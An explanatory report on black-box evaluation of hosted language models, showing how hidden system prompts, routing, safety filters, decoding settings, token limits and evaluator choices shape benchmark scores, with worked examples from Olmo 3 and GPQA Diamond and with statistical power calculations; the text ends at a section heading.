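# Black-box evaluation of hosted language models: what the scores measure and why they cannot isolate architecture

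## How a hosted language model produces an answer and a score

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their strongest models on their own computers and sell access to them through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets another program send text and receive a reply. Researchers, businesses and governments use benchmarks to compare these hosted models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the replies, and the resulting score is usually a percentage.

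Outsiders can rarely look inside a hosted language model, so they send inputs and read outputs. This is called black-box evaluation. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed model as a hidden procedure that takes in text and returns text. The network is often only one part of that procedure. A benchmark percentage is therefore an end-to-end score that depends on everything between the question and the graded answer, including the evaluator's own software.

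### The network and what surrounds it

A network's architecture is the types, sizes and arrangement of its layers. A stack of 32 identical layers has a different architecture from a stack of 64. The network's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts. If a laboratory trains the 32-layer architecture twice on different text, it gets two models with the same architecture but different weights, and they may answer the same question differently.

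In the first stage of training, the network learns only to predict text. The result is called a base model. Given "The capital of France is", a base model will probably continue with "Paris". Given an exam question, it may continue with an answer or with another exam question, since both patterns occur in the text it learned from. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, or into a reasoning model that works through a problem before it answers. For example, a laboratory might train the base model on thousands of questions with good replies, so that it reliably answers exam questions. Post-training changes the weights but normally does not change the architecture.

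A served system is everything that shapes a hosted model's reply: weights, hidden instructions, decoding, safeguards, routing, tools and hosting software. If two companies host the same weights but only one adds a hidden instruction to be brief, they are running different served systems. An endpoint is the address where one company accepts requests for one named model. For example, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120B, so other companies can host it. Novita and Cerebras each offer it at their own endpoint.

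### From the evaluator's script to the network

GPQA Diamond is a benchmark of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. The research group Epoch AI used it to explain how many choices go into even a simple evaluation. Each question and its four options are fixed, but the evaluator has to put them in a prompt template, which typically asks for step-by-step reasoning and a last line of the form "Answer: B". The evaluator's script then adds a model name, settings, a limit on the number of tokens in the reply and perhaps a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message), and sends the request to an endpoint.

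The company next routes the request to a model and to particular machines running particular software. The name in the request may not always refer to the same model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that, for the company's cybersecurity models, what an alias resolves to can change and depends on the customer's approved access. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing AI systems for business use, lists what the serving route can impose, including its own limit on reply length, numerical precision and parser for tool calls. A benchmark that never checks the route cannot distinguish a model's failure from a refusal by the route. *IBIB* found no documented case of a benchmark attributing a route's limit to the model, but leaderboards do not keep the records that would reveal one.

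The company may then add its own system prompt before the evaluator's text. The programmer Simon Willison reports in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (2025) that he asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API. It gave the correct date, which it could not have learned in training, and still did so when he supplied his own system prompt. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, one developer posted what appears to be the text of a longer hidden message, with defaults for tone, formatting and length. OpenAI did not confirm it there. If the text is genuine, scores on a benchmark that rewards full explanations partly reflect a default towards short ones.

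Input filters check the request before the network answers. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 into risk levels and can return an error or end a customer's access after repeated high-risk requests. Anthropic runs safety classifiers, separate programs that can decline a request before or during the reply. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal arrives as a normal response with a special stop reason, and its content may be empty. Harmless life-science work can trigger the biology classifier, so a biology question in a science benchmark might too.

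The evaluator can also request a fallback model to handle declined requests. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets a script specify up to three. The response includes the name of the model that produced the answer, but a script that ignores this field will attribute the answer to the model it originally requested. In a longer conversation, Anthropic may send later turns straight to the fallback model for about an hour.

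### From probabilities to a reply

The network processes the hidden instructions, the evaluator's instructions and the question as one text. Suppose its reply has reached the word "Answer:" and the probabilities for the next token are 0.50 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.05 for D. The network's computation for this step ends with these probabilities, and the decoding settings determine how a letter is chosen from them.

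Temperature controls how strongly the choice favours likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the four probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, which after rescaling gives about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01. At temperature 0, the software takes the most likely token, A. Top-p removes the least likely tokens. A top-p of 0.75 keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.75, here A and B, and rescales their probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), part of a shared specification for model APIs, includes both as request settings, with temperature ranging from 0 to 2.

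If B is the correct answer, the network is right on 0% of attempts at temperature 0, 30% at temperature 1, and 37.5% when the evaluator adds the top-p limit, even though its weights and the probabilities it computes stay the same.

The software appends the chosen token to the text, the network computes new probabilities, and the process repeats until the reply ends. A different token early on can therefore change the rest of the reply. Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical replies. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) attributes some of the remaining variation to batching, which means processing several requests together. Batching can slightly alter how the arithmetic is rounded, which is enough to change the choice between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

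A reasoning model also produces hidden text before its visible answer. OpenAI lets customers control how much reasoning the model does through a reasoning effort setting, which can range from "none" to "max" depending on the model. The API returns the number of reasoning tokens but not the reasoning itself. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, a request to turn reasoning off in either model produces an error.

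Hidden reasoning counts towards the token limit, so a model can reach the limit before it starts its visible answer. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. *aiXamine* (2026), a test suite for safety, security and privacy, has a default limit of 2,048. That is plenty for a short direct reply, but a reasoning model could use it all on a hard science question and score zero because it produced no answer.

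The reply may also include tool calls, which are requests to run a search, a calculator or a piece of code. Other software, sometimes run by the company, carries out the call and adds the result to the text, and the network then continues. In tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the evaluator often supplies a harness, which many papers call a scaffold. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent, including its prompts, tools, retries and stopping rules. A plain GPQA Diamond run needs neither tools nor a harness.

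Output filters are the last stage on the company's side. For some biology and cybersecurity requests, OpenAI runs an extra automated check that can delay or withhold a finished reply, as *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes.

### From the reply to a percentage

The script may receive a full answer, a partial answer, a refusal or an error message. It usually retries after errors such as a timeout or an overloaded server. *aiXamine* allows up to five retries, with growing pauses between them, before it marks the prompt as failed. When Epoch AI compared hosting companies, it allowed three retries and then counted the question as wrong. For its regular leaderboard, it normally reruns questions until no errors remain. Both of Epoch AI's policies are reasonable, but counting failed questions as wrong makes unreliable hosting part of the score, while rerunning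 them largely removes that effect.

The script then searches the text for the answer. On GPQA Diamond it usually looks for a pattern such as "Answer:" followed by a letter, and a pattern that is too strict will miss "I would choose (B)". Evaluators also differ in how they score replies that don't match the pattern. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), which grades a two-way classification task by keyword, excludes them from the accuracy and reports separately how many replies were valid. A system with 150 right answers, 38 wrong ones and 10 unreadable replies scores 75.8% if the unreadable ones count as wrong and 79.8% if they are excluded.

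Open-ended replies need a different kind of grader, often a second language model. In *aiXamine*, gpt-oss-120B grades the tests that have no specialised judge, and its scores correlate at 0.985 with those of another model, Gemma3-27B. This correlation is stronger evidence against an error unique to one judge than against an error both share, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check model judges against human judgements as well.

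Finally, the script combines the grades into a score, which depends on the method used. A question that a system gets right on 30% of attempts earns 30% credit if the score is a mean over attempts. Under "pass@4", which gives full credit if any of four attempts succeeds, the same question earns about 76% on average.

### The score as a function of its parts

In words, a score is what the architecture, the weights, the rest of the served system and the evaluator's setup jointly produce on a fixed set of questions, plus sampling error. In notation:

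S = f(A, W, R, I, G, D, T, H, E) + ε

| Symbol | Part | Access from outside |
|---|---|---|
| A | Architecture | Invisible in most closed models, public in models with published weights |
| W | Weights, including changes from post-training | Invisible in closed models, public in models with published weights |
| R | Routing | The evaluator sets the model name and can sometimes observe which model answered; the choice of machine is invisible |
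| I | Hidden instructions | Mostly invisible, though companies publish some and tests reveal others |
| G | Safeguards | Observable when they block a request and the API reports it; the evaluator can sometimes set a fallback |
| D | Decoding settings and reasoning effort | The evaluator can set those that the API accepts; the length of hidden reasoning is often observable, its text is not |
| T | Tools and harness | The evaluator can set its own; the company's are at best partly observable |
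| H | Hosting software, hardware and numerical precision | Mostly invisible, apart from symptoms such as errors and cut-off replies |
| E | Evaluator's prompt template, token limit, retries, answer extraction and grading | The evaluator sets all of it |

The last term, ε, covers chance. Part of it comes from the random choice of tokens, and repeated runs shrink that part. Another part arises because the benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions. This part matters when someone uses the score to estimate how a system would do on similar questions in general, and rerunning the same questions does not reduce it. For a system that would answer 75% of all such questions correctly, the score from one run on 198 of them has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 198), or about 3 percentage points. Two such systems can easily score several points apart by chance. NIST, the US standards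 institute, has published more refined methods for estimating this uncertainty and illustrated them on 22 leading models.

Isolating one part of the function means changing that part, holding the other eight fixed and comparing the scores, with enough runs and questions to distinguish a difference from ε. Anything else that changes at the same time is a confound, since it could explain the result instead. An outsider can change the temperature and keep the rest of the request the same, but cannot confirm that the company's routing, hidden instructions and hosting stayed the same between the two runs. This makes it difficult to trace behaviour to the network, which Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem.

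The parts also interact. A limit of 2,048 tokens may not hurt the score at low reasoning effort but may lower it sharply at the highest setting, so an effect measured at one combination of settings may not hold at another. Changing the architecture A also requires changing the weights W, because weights learned by one design do not generally fit another. The closest available experiment to changing A alone is to train both designs on the same data by the same method.

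Few published comparisons fully meet this standard. The eight cases below were chosen because each comes as close as published evidence allows to changing only one part. The first compares a base model with the assistant built from it, which changes W under a fixed A. Others vary the prompt and decoding settings (E and D), the hosting company (mainly H), the safeguards (G), or the harness and web search (T). One case compares results across dates, and another compares an API with a chat product. In both, little more than the model's name stays constant, and several hidden parts may change at once. The last case changes the architecture and holds nearly everything else fixed.

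## Testing a base model and testing the assistant built from it: Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit. Ai2 published the training data, the code and the weights from each stage of training, so anyone can test the same network before and after it became an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the process for two sizes, with about 7 billion and 32 billion weights (7B and 32B).

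Each size began as a base model. Ai2 trained it on more than 5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code (pretraining), then on 100 billion tokens richer in maths, code and question answering (midtraining), and finally on long documents. Ai2 then built three kinds of model from the base. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero is made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base. The layers stay the same throughout, unlike in Olmo Hybrid, the subject of the last case.

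Think went through three steps of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse replies. Reinforcement learning (RL) then rewards replies that pass a check, such as having the correct final answer. Instruct went through the same steps, but it started from the Think model as it stood after SFT rather than from the base model.

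### Two ways to score one question

Here is an invented test question. A shop cuts the price of an $80 coat by 25%, then raises the new price by 25%. What does the coat cost now: (A) $80, (B) $75, (C) $70 or (D) $85? The cut brings the price to $60 and the rise adds $15, so the answer is B.

Evaluators usually use likelihood scoring to test a base model on this kind of question. They put a few solved questions before the new one, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes for the previous Olmo generation, and end the prompt with "Answer:". These examples give the model a pattern to continue. The software then reads the probability of each letter as the next token and counts the most likely letter as the model's answer, without having the model generate any text.

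An assistant normally gets generation scoring, which grades the answer in its written reply, as in the GPQA Diamond example.

Suppose the probabilities for the first token are as follows:

| First token | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.46 | 0.030 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.945 |

Likelihood scoring marks the base model wrong because the model gives A a higher probability than B. It also marks the assistant wrong, although the assistant would have started its answer with a sentence such as "The price after the cut is $60". Generation scoring lets the assistant finish that sentence, reach $75 and answer B, so the same weights are marked right on the same question.

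Real assistants show the same effect. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested six of them on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the most likely first letter differed from the written answer on 51.4% of questions. The model scored 34.9% by first letter and 41.0% by written answer. The gap was smaller for Llama 2 70B Chat (53.9% and 55.6%). *Look at the Text* (2024) found a larger gap for the Gemma 7B assistant (30.2% and 50.8%). Written answers can also score lower. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, while the first-letter method still produced an answer to grade.

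Adding up the probabilities of all the permitted answers can catch some of these failures. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this and treats a median sum below 0.5 as a warning. In the invented example, the sum is 0.95 for the base model and 0.055 for the assistant. In one of the paper's real examples, the permitted answers were five numbers, but the model was about to write the letter A. The five numbers together had a probability of about 5 in a trillion, and the scoring method still rescaled their probabilities into a result. A score can still be useful when the sum is low, since some of the tiny probabilities tested in the paper ranked right answers above wrong ones.

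Likelihood scoring can also use the text of an answer instead of its letter. If "$75" consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5, its probability is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities, so evaluators often adjust for length. For small experimental models, Ai2 measures bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the correct answer's probability divided by the answer's length in bytes. For "$75", this is 2.74 / 3, or about 0.91. Lower is better. This measure can improve while a model's top choice is still wrong.

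### From base model to assistant

Ettinger and colleagues report three benchmarks for both the base and the assistants: MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a set of 23 reasoning tasks) and MATH (competition maths problems). These are the 7B scores, in per cent:

| 7B version | Test suite | MMLU | BBH | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base after pretraining | Base | 62.3 | – | 12.2 |
| Base after midtraining | Base | 66.9 | – | 41.4 |
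| Final base | Base | 66.9 | 63.5 | 39.8 |
| Think after SFT | Chat | 74.9 | 84.1 | 94.4 |
| Think after DPO | Chat | 74.8 | 83.7 | 92.4 |
| Final Think | Chat | 77.8 | 86.6 | 95.1 |
| Instruct after SFT | Chat | 67.1 | 51.0 | 65.1 |
| Instruct after DPO | Chat | 69.1 | 69.3 | 79.6 |
| Final Instruct | Chat | 69.1 | 71.2 | 87.3 |

The MATH score rises from 39.8% for the base model to 94.4% for the assistant, but the test also changes. In the chat suite, models get no solved examples, write out their reasoning, and can use up to 32,768 tokens. The evaluators sample at temperature 0.6 and remove the reasoning trace before grading. MMLU changes more than MATH does. The base suite uses a multiple-choice format, which evaluators normally score by comparing the likelihoods of the options, while the chat suite uses written answers. MATH has no options to compare, so the base model also had to write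 its solutions, but the prompt and settings still differed. Some of the 55-point gain on MATH may therefore come from the change in test rather than from training.

Comparisons within one test suite are easier to interpret. Midtraining raised the base model's MATH score from 12.2% to 41.4%. The midtraining data included instructions and reasoning traces, so the base model had already been trained on text resembling an assistant's work. When Ai2 left those two kinds of data out of an earlier mix, the average maths score was 43.1%, compared with 48.7% with them included.

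The largest change within the chat suite is between Think after SFT and Instruct after SFT, where BBH drops from 84.1% to 51.0% and MATH from 94.4% to 65.1%. Repeated runs of these benchmarks typically vary by less than half a point, so chance cannot explain the drops. The most likely reason is that Ai2 trained Instruct to answer without a long reasoning trace. The earlier training in reasoning still helped. In a separate comparison, an Instruct model that started from Think scored 65.9% on MATH, compared with 60.3% for one that did not.

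On BBH, Instruct after SFT also scores lower than the base model, at 51.0% compared with 63.5%. The 32B family shows the same drop, from 77.6% for the base model to 69.0% after SFT, before later training raises Instruct to 84.0%. The test also changed between the base and SFT evaluations, so these drops don't establish that SFT damaged the model's reasoning.

A small change in output format can sharply lower a generation score. In trial runs, Ai2 added special markers to the midtraining data to separate turns in a chat. The resulting models produced these markers in their test replies, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 49.43% to 0. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to failures in extracting the answers. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.02%.

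Separating the effect of training from the effect of the test method requires testing both the base model and the assistant with both methods, which gives four scores. Anyone with enough computing power can produce these scores if the weights are published.

### Why hosted products rarely allow the base-model test

Companies rarely host the base versions of their models. Even developers that publish weights sometimes withhold those of the base model, as Alibaba did with Qwen 3 32B. Michaelov and colleagues cite the original GPT-3 as an example of a language model that a company hosted without the surrounding system.

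The other obstacle is access to probabilities. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists what the main APIs return, for models released up to March 2026:

| Model | Token probabilities through the API |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Up to 20 most likely tokens |
| GPT-5 | None |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Up to 5, in some configurations |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to 20 |
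| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None |
| All Claude models | None |

Likelihood scoring needs the probabilities of tokens that the evaluator chooses, and a short list of the most likely tokens often omits them. In the coat example, the assistant's five most likely first tokens could all be words such as "The" and "First", with no letter among them. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, an early model from AI21 Labs, that has provided probabilities for chosen tokens or for all tokens.

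An evaluator can instead send the same request many times and count the replies, but this is expensive. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) mentions this fallback. If an evaluator sent the coat question 1,000 times, about 30 of the assistant's replies would start with A and 20 with B. The expected difference of 10 has a standard error of about 7, so even this many requests could not reliably show which letter is more likely.

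### Replacing a grammar test with a question about grammar

Without probabilities, evaluators may turn the original test into a question. Michaelov and colleagues give grammar as an example. The most reliable way to find out whether a model can produce grammatical text is to compare the probabilities it gives to a grammatical sentence and a minimally different ungrammatical one, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". If a hosted model returns only text, the evaluator has to ask it which sentence is grammatical. To answer, the model has to understand the question and make a judgement about language. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) treats this as a separate ability from distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

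*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) ran both kinds of test on base models and assistants, using pairs of sentences that cover 67 grammatical patterns. The question version asked about each sentence separately and checked whether "Yes" was more probable for the grammatical one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Sentence probability | Yes/no question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, base | 77.3 | 52.9 |
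| Gemma 4 31B, base | 77.4 | 81.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B, assistant | 58.9 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 75.3 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, assistant | 76.4 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, assistant | 75.2 | 87.2 |

The two Gemma base models score almost the same on sentence probability, but their scores on the question differ by 28 points. Someone who saw only the question results might conclude that the smaller model has learned very little English grammar. For Gemma 4 31B, post-training lowers the score on one test by 18.5 points and raises the score on the other by 7.2.

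White and Arase suggest that after post-training, the probability of a bare sentence may partly reflect a preference for dialogue format. They write that post-training consistently lowers this score, but in their results it drops sharply in only one of three model families, falling slightly for Qwen and rising slightly for Llama. The question score rises in all three, which fits Michaelov and colleagues' warning that such questions favour models with more post-training. Comparing a hosted assistant with an open base model in this way could therefore overstate the assistant's advantage in grammar.

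Even White and Arase's question test uses probabilities. With text alone, an assistant that answers "Yes" to both sentences reveals no preference between them.

Sentence probability is an imperfect measure of grammar too, since a grammatical sentence can be very unlikely. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states judged grammar better than the model's probabilities did. That method needs more access to the model than likelihood scoring does.

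### What a base-model test misses

People use the finished assistant, and one base model can lead to very different assistants. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B and Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B come from the same base model, which scores 76.2% on MMLU. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Think scores 78.1% and Instruct 57.9%. On Ai2's safety tests, Think scores 83.6% and Instruct 89.5%. Because the two assistants share a base, no test of the base could reveal either difference.

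An assistant can also change considerably while its base stays the same. After releasing Olmo 3 Think 32B, Ai2 extended the model's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps to make version 3.1. The MMLU score rose only from 85.4% to 86.4%, but the safety score rose from 68.8% to 83.6%. The score on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, rose from 47.6% to 68.1%.

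Some of what users notice depends on deliberate choices in post-training. Preference tuning tended to make Instruct wordy, so Ai2 kept only chat pairs whose replies differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered maths scores at that stage, but Ai2's staff almost always preferred the shorter replies. Likelihood scoring cannot detect wordiness, because the model never writes a reply. It also bypasses the rest of the served system.

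## The same questions under different prompts and decoding settings: GPQA Diamond

In the Olmo 3 comparison, the model's weights changed while its architecture stayed the same. An evaluator can also change a score without changing the model, by changing the wording around each question or the rules for picking tokens. GPQA Diamond is a useful example because everyone who runs it uses the same 198 questions and answer options.

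### Four ways to ask the same question

The creators of GPQA published their own test code, but evaluators now usually rewrite the test for a library that runs many benchmarks. Epoch AI compared four of these versions:

| Library | Instruction to the model | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI) | Asks for the correct answer and ends with "Let's think step by step" | None | 0 |
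| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Asks for step-by-step thinking and a last line such as "Answer: B" | "You are a helpful assistant" for GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, longer texts for some other models, none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss test code (OpenAI) | Gives the question first, then asks for a final A, B, C or D | None | 1 |
| openbench (Groq) | Asks for a last line such as "Answer: B" | "You are a helpful assistant" | 0.5 |

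The simple-evals and openbench prompts have the same wording, except that openbench leaves out the request to think step by step. For GPT-4.1, the system message and temperature also match, so comparing its scores on the two prompts would isolate the effect of that request. Most other pairs of setups differ in several ways. If a model scored higher with the gpt-oss code than with lm-evaluation-harness, the template or the temperature could be the reason.

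Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Repeated runs with an identical setup varied by about as much. Epoch AI also found that the scores developers report match those from independent runs, even though everyone implements the test differently. For a modern reasoning model on a simple multiple-choice test, the choice of ordinary prompt template seems to matter little.

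Epoch AI notes that prompt wording mattered more for earlier models. Most assistants of 2023 and early 2024 had no built-in reasoning stage, so a phrase such as "think step by step" could determine whether the model worked through a problem or answered immediately. Prompts can still have a large effect in agent tasks.

They can also interfere with a model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.1 usually follows an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating", but in Anthropic's tests Claude Fable 5.2 kept thinking despite such an instruction at medium effort and above. An evaluator who gave both models a template with that instruction would be comparing direct answers from Fable 5.1 with reasoned answers from Fable 5.2.

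### How far chance can move a score

The standard error on 198 questions is again about 3 percentage points at a score of 77%, the midpoint of the range that Epoch AI found. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 71% to 83%.

A difference between two scores is less certain than either score. If two systems each answer a separate sample of 198 questions, the standard error of the difference is √(3.0² + 3.0²), or 4.2 points. Two equally good systems can therefore easily differ by up to about 8 points by chance.

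The gap between 74% and 80% in Epoch AI's test is smaller than that. By the same formula, its 95% interval runs from about −2 to +14 points. The data are compatible with no effect, but also with an effect large enough to reorder a leaderboard. The two scores are also the lowest and highest of several, so chance alone would separate them more than two scores picked in advance.

To plan a test, an evaluator needs to know how many questions it takes to detect a gap of a given size. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real gap of that size in 80% of attempts. For a 3-point gap around 77%, with a 5% rate of false alarms, the calculation is

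n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.177 + 0.177) / 0.03² ≈ 3,100 questions per system.

Here 0.177 is 0.77 × 0.23, the variance of one right-or-wrong answer. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, about one-sixteenth of the number this calculation requires, so this kind of comparison can reliably detect only gaps of about 12 points or more.

### Comparing answers question by question

These calculations ignore that both systems usually answer the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two systems question by question, since they tend to do worse on the same questions.

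Suppose systems X and Y both get 140 of the 198 questions right and both get 40 wrong. Only X is right on 12, and only Y is right on 6. X scores 76.8% and Y scores 73.7%, a gap of 3.0 points. The unpaired formula gives this gap a standard error of 4.3 points. The paired formula uses the variation in the question-by-question differences, which are zero on 180 questions, and gives 2.1 points. The gap is still not statistically significant. If the systems continued to disagree on 9% of questions, a paired analysis would need about 800 questions to detect the gap with 80% power, compared with about 3,100 for an unpaired analysis.

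Pairing requires the results for each question, but many published leaderboards give only the total. A paired analysis must also account for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

### What repeated runs can and cannot fix

Running the same questions again shrinks only the part of the uncertainty that comes from sampling answers. Miller's formula shows by how much:

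variance of the score = (V + N/K) / n

V measures how much the system's chance of success varies across questions. N is the average noise from sampling an answer to a given question, K is the number of runs, and n is the number of questions.

If the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, V is 1/12 and N is 1/6. Two runs then cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

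Miller applies this to a paired comparison on 198 questions in which the two systems' chances of success have a correlation of 0.5. Going from one run to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from 12.9 to 6.8 points. (Miller prints 13.2 and 7.5 because the paper mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9, when its stated assumptions give 1/12.) Even with unlimited runs, the smallest detectable gap would be 5.7 points. Evaluators usually average 8 to 32 runs of GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch AI, so they already remove most of the noise that repeated runs can remove.

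Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, measured this noise by running Llama 3.1 8B Instruct ten times on the same 150 problems from GSM8K. The temperature was 0.7, and the prompt, settings and hosting company did not change. Scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 10 differed by at least 3 points, so a rule that treats a 3-point drop as a real decline would often raise a false alarm. A paired test showed no significant difference between any two runs.

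The ten scores have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, compared with 3.0 points from the single-run formula. Most of the uncertainty in that formula comes from the choice of questions, and Arnob used the same questions in every run. Arnob estimates that five repeats would lower the smallest detectable change from 8.15 to 3.6 points. More repeats would keep lowering it, without the limit in Miller's example, because the estimate counts only the noise from sampling answers. Arnob's estimate is useful for checking whether a system has changed on these 150 problems, while Miller's calculation is meant for judging which system is better on problems of this kind.

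Repeated runs also do not remove systematic errors. If the answer key is wrong on a question, every run repeats the scoring error. If a template suits a system poorly, more runs with that template only give a more precise estimate of a low score. The evaluator has to vary the template to find out how much it affects the score.

Small samples remain a problem in harder benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond among its legacy tests. Its current index includes 40 hard science problems, each run five times, and 66 computer tasks, each run three times. If a system always solved 20 of the 40 science problems and always failed the other 20, it would score exactly 50% in every run. As an estimate of its success on similar problems, that score would still have a standard error of about 8 points.

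### What the settings do to a score

Temperature and top-p can change the expected score as well as the noise around it. Suppose a test has two questions. On one, the network gives the right letter a probability of 0.60 and the wrong letters 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The other is the earlier decoding example, in which the right letter has 0.30 and the wrong letters 0.50, 0.15 and 0.05. These are the expected scores if the model answers immediately with a letter:

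| Setting | Right on the first question | Right on the second question | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 83% | 25% | 54% |
| Temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.75 | 71% | 37.5% | 54% |

The four libraries use default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. A reasoning model samples thousands of tokens before it gives its final letter, so the effect of temperature on its score is much harder to predict.

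Evaluators sometimes lower the temperature to make results more repeatable. Miller advises against this because it may only shift the uncertainty from runs to questions. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the test. At temperature 0, the model always answers correctly where that chance was above one-half and always answers incorrectly where it was below. The noise between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is then no more precise than before, and repeating it no longer helps. If the chances are instead spread evenly between one-third and 1, temperature 0 also raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

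In Arnob's experiment, five runs at temperature 0 differed by only 0.67 points, which is one problem out of 150. The smaller range makes the score easier to reproduce, but not a better estimate of how the model would do on other maths problems.

The effect of reasoning effort on the score depends on the output limit. Suppose a system gets 139 of the 198 questions right at low effort, with every reply within 8,000 tokens. At high effort and without a limit, it would get 158 right, but 40 of its replies would exceed 8,000 tokens, including 26 of the right ones. An 8,000-token limit would cut off those 26 replies before they gave an answer, leaving 132 right. High effort would then appear to lower the score from 70.2% to 66.7%, although without the limit it would raise the score to 79.8%.

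Real replies can be much longer than that. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA Diamond, and some hosting companies set lower limits.

### Which settings a caller can still choose

OpenAI and Anthropic no longer let callers choose the temperature freely on their strongest reasoning models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol offer five levels of effort, from "low" to "max", but not "none", so callers cannot set either value on those models. On smaller models such as GPT-6 Luna, callers can still turn reasoning off and set the temperature.

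Anthropic tells callers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k (a limit on how many of the likeliest tokens the software considers) for Claude Fable 5.2. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, which covers an earlier version on Amazon's cloud, requires temperature to be 1 or unset, and top-p to be unset or at least 0.99 but below 1. The default temperature in lm-evaluation-harness is 0, which those limits don't allow.

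Claude Fable 5.2 has five effort levels and defaults to "high". Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to "medium", so an evaluator who omits the setting will test the two models at different levels. Claude Fable 5.2 can produce up to 128,000 tokens per request, and the caller can set a lower limit.

Google still documents temperature as an adjustable setting. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* also describes a seed, a number meant to make the random choices repeatable, but Google makes only a "best effort" to return the same reply. According to Google Cloud, callers can set Gemini 3.1 Pro's thinking level to low, medium or high, and the default is high. Models from different companies may do different amounts of reasoning at settings with the same label, such as "high".

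Some services accept a setting and then ignore it without returning an error. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from many companies, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude 5 Sonnet, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. An evaluator could send the same questions at temperatures 0 and 1, get similar scores and conclude that temperature has no effect, even though neither value reached the model.

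### Why replies vary even at temperature 0

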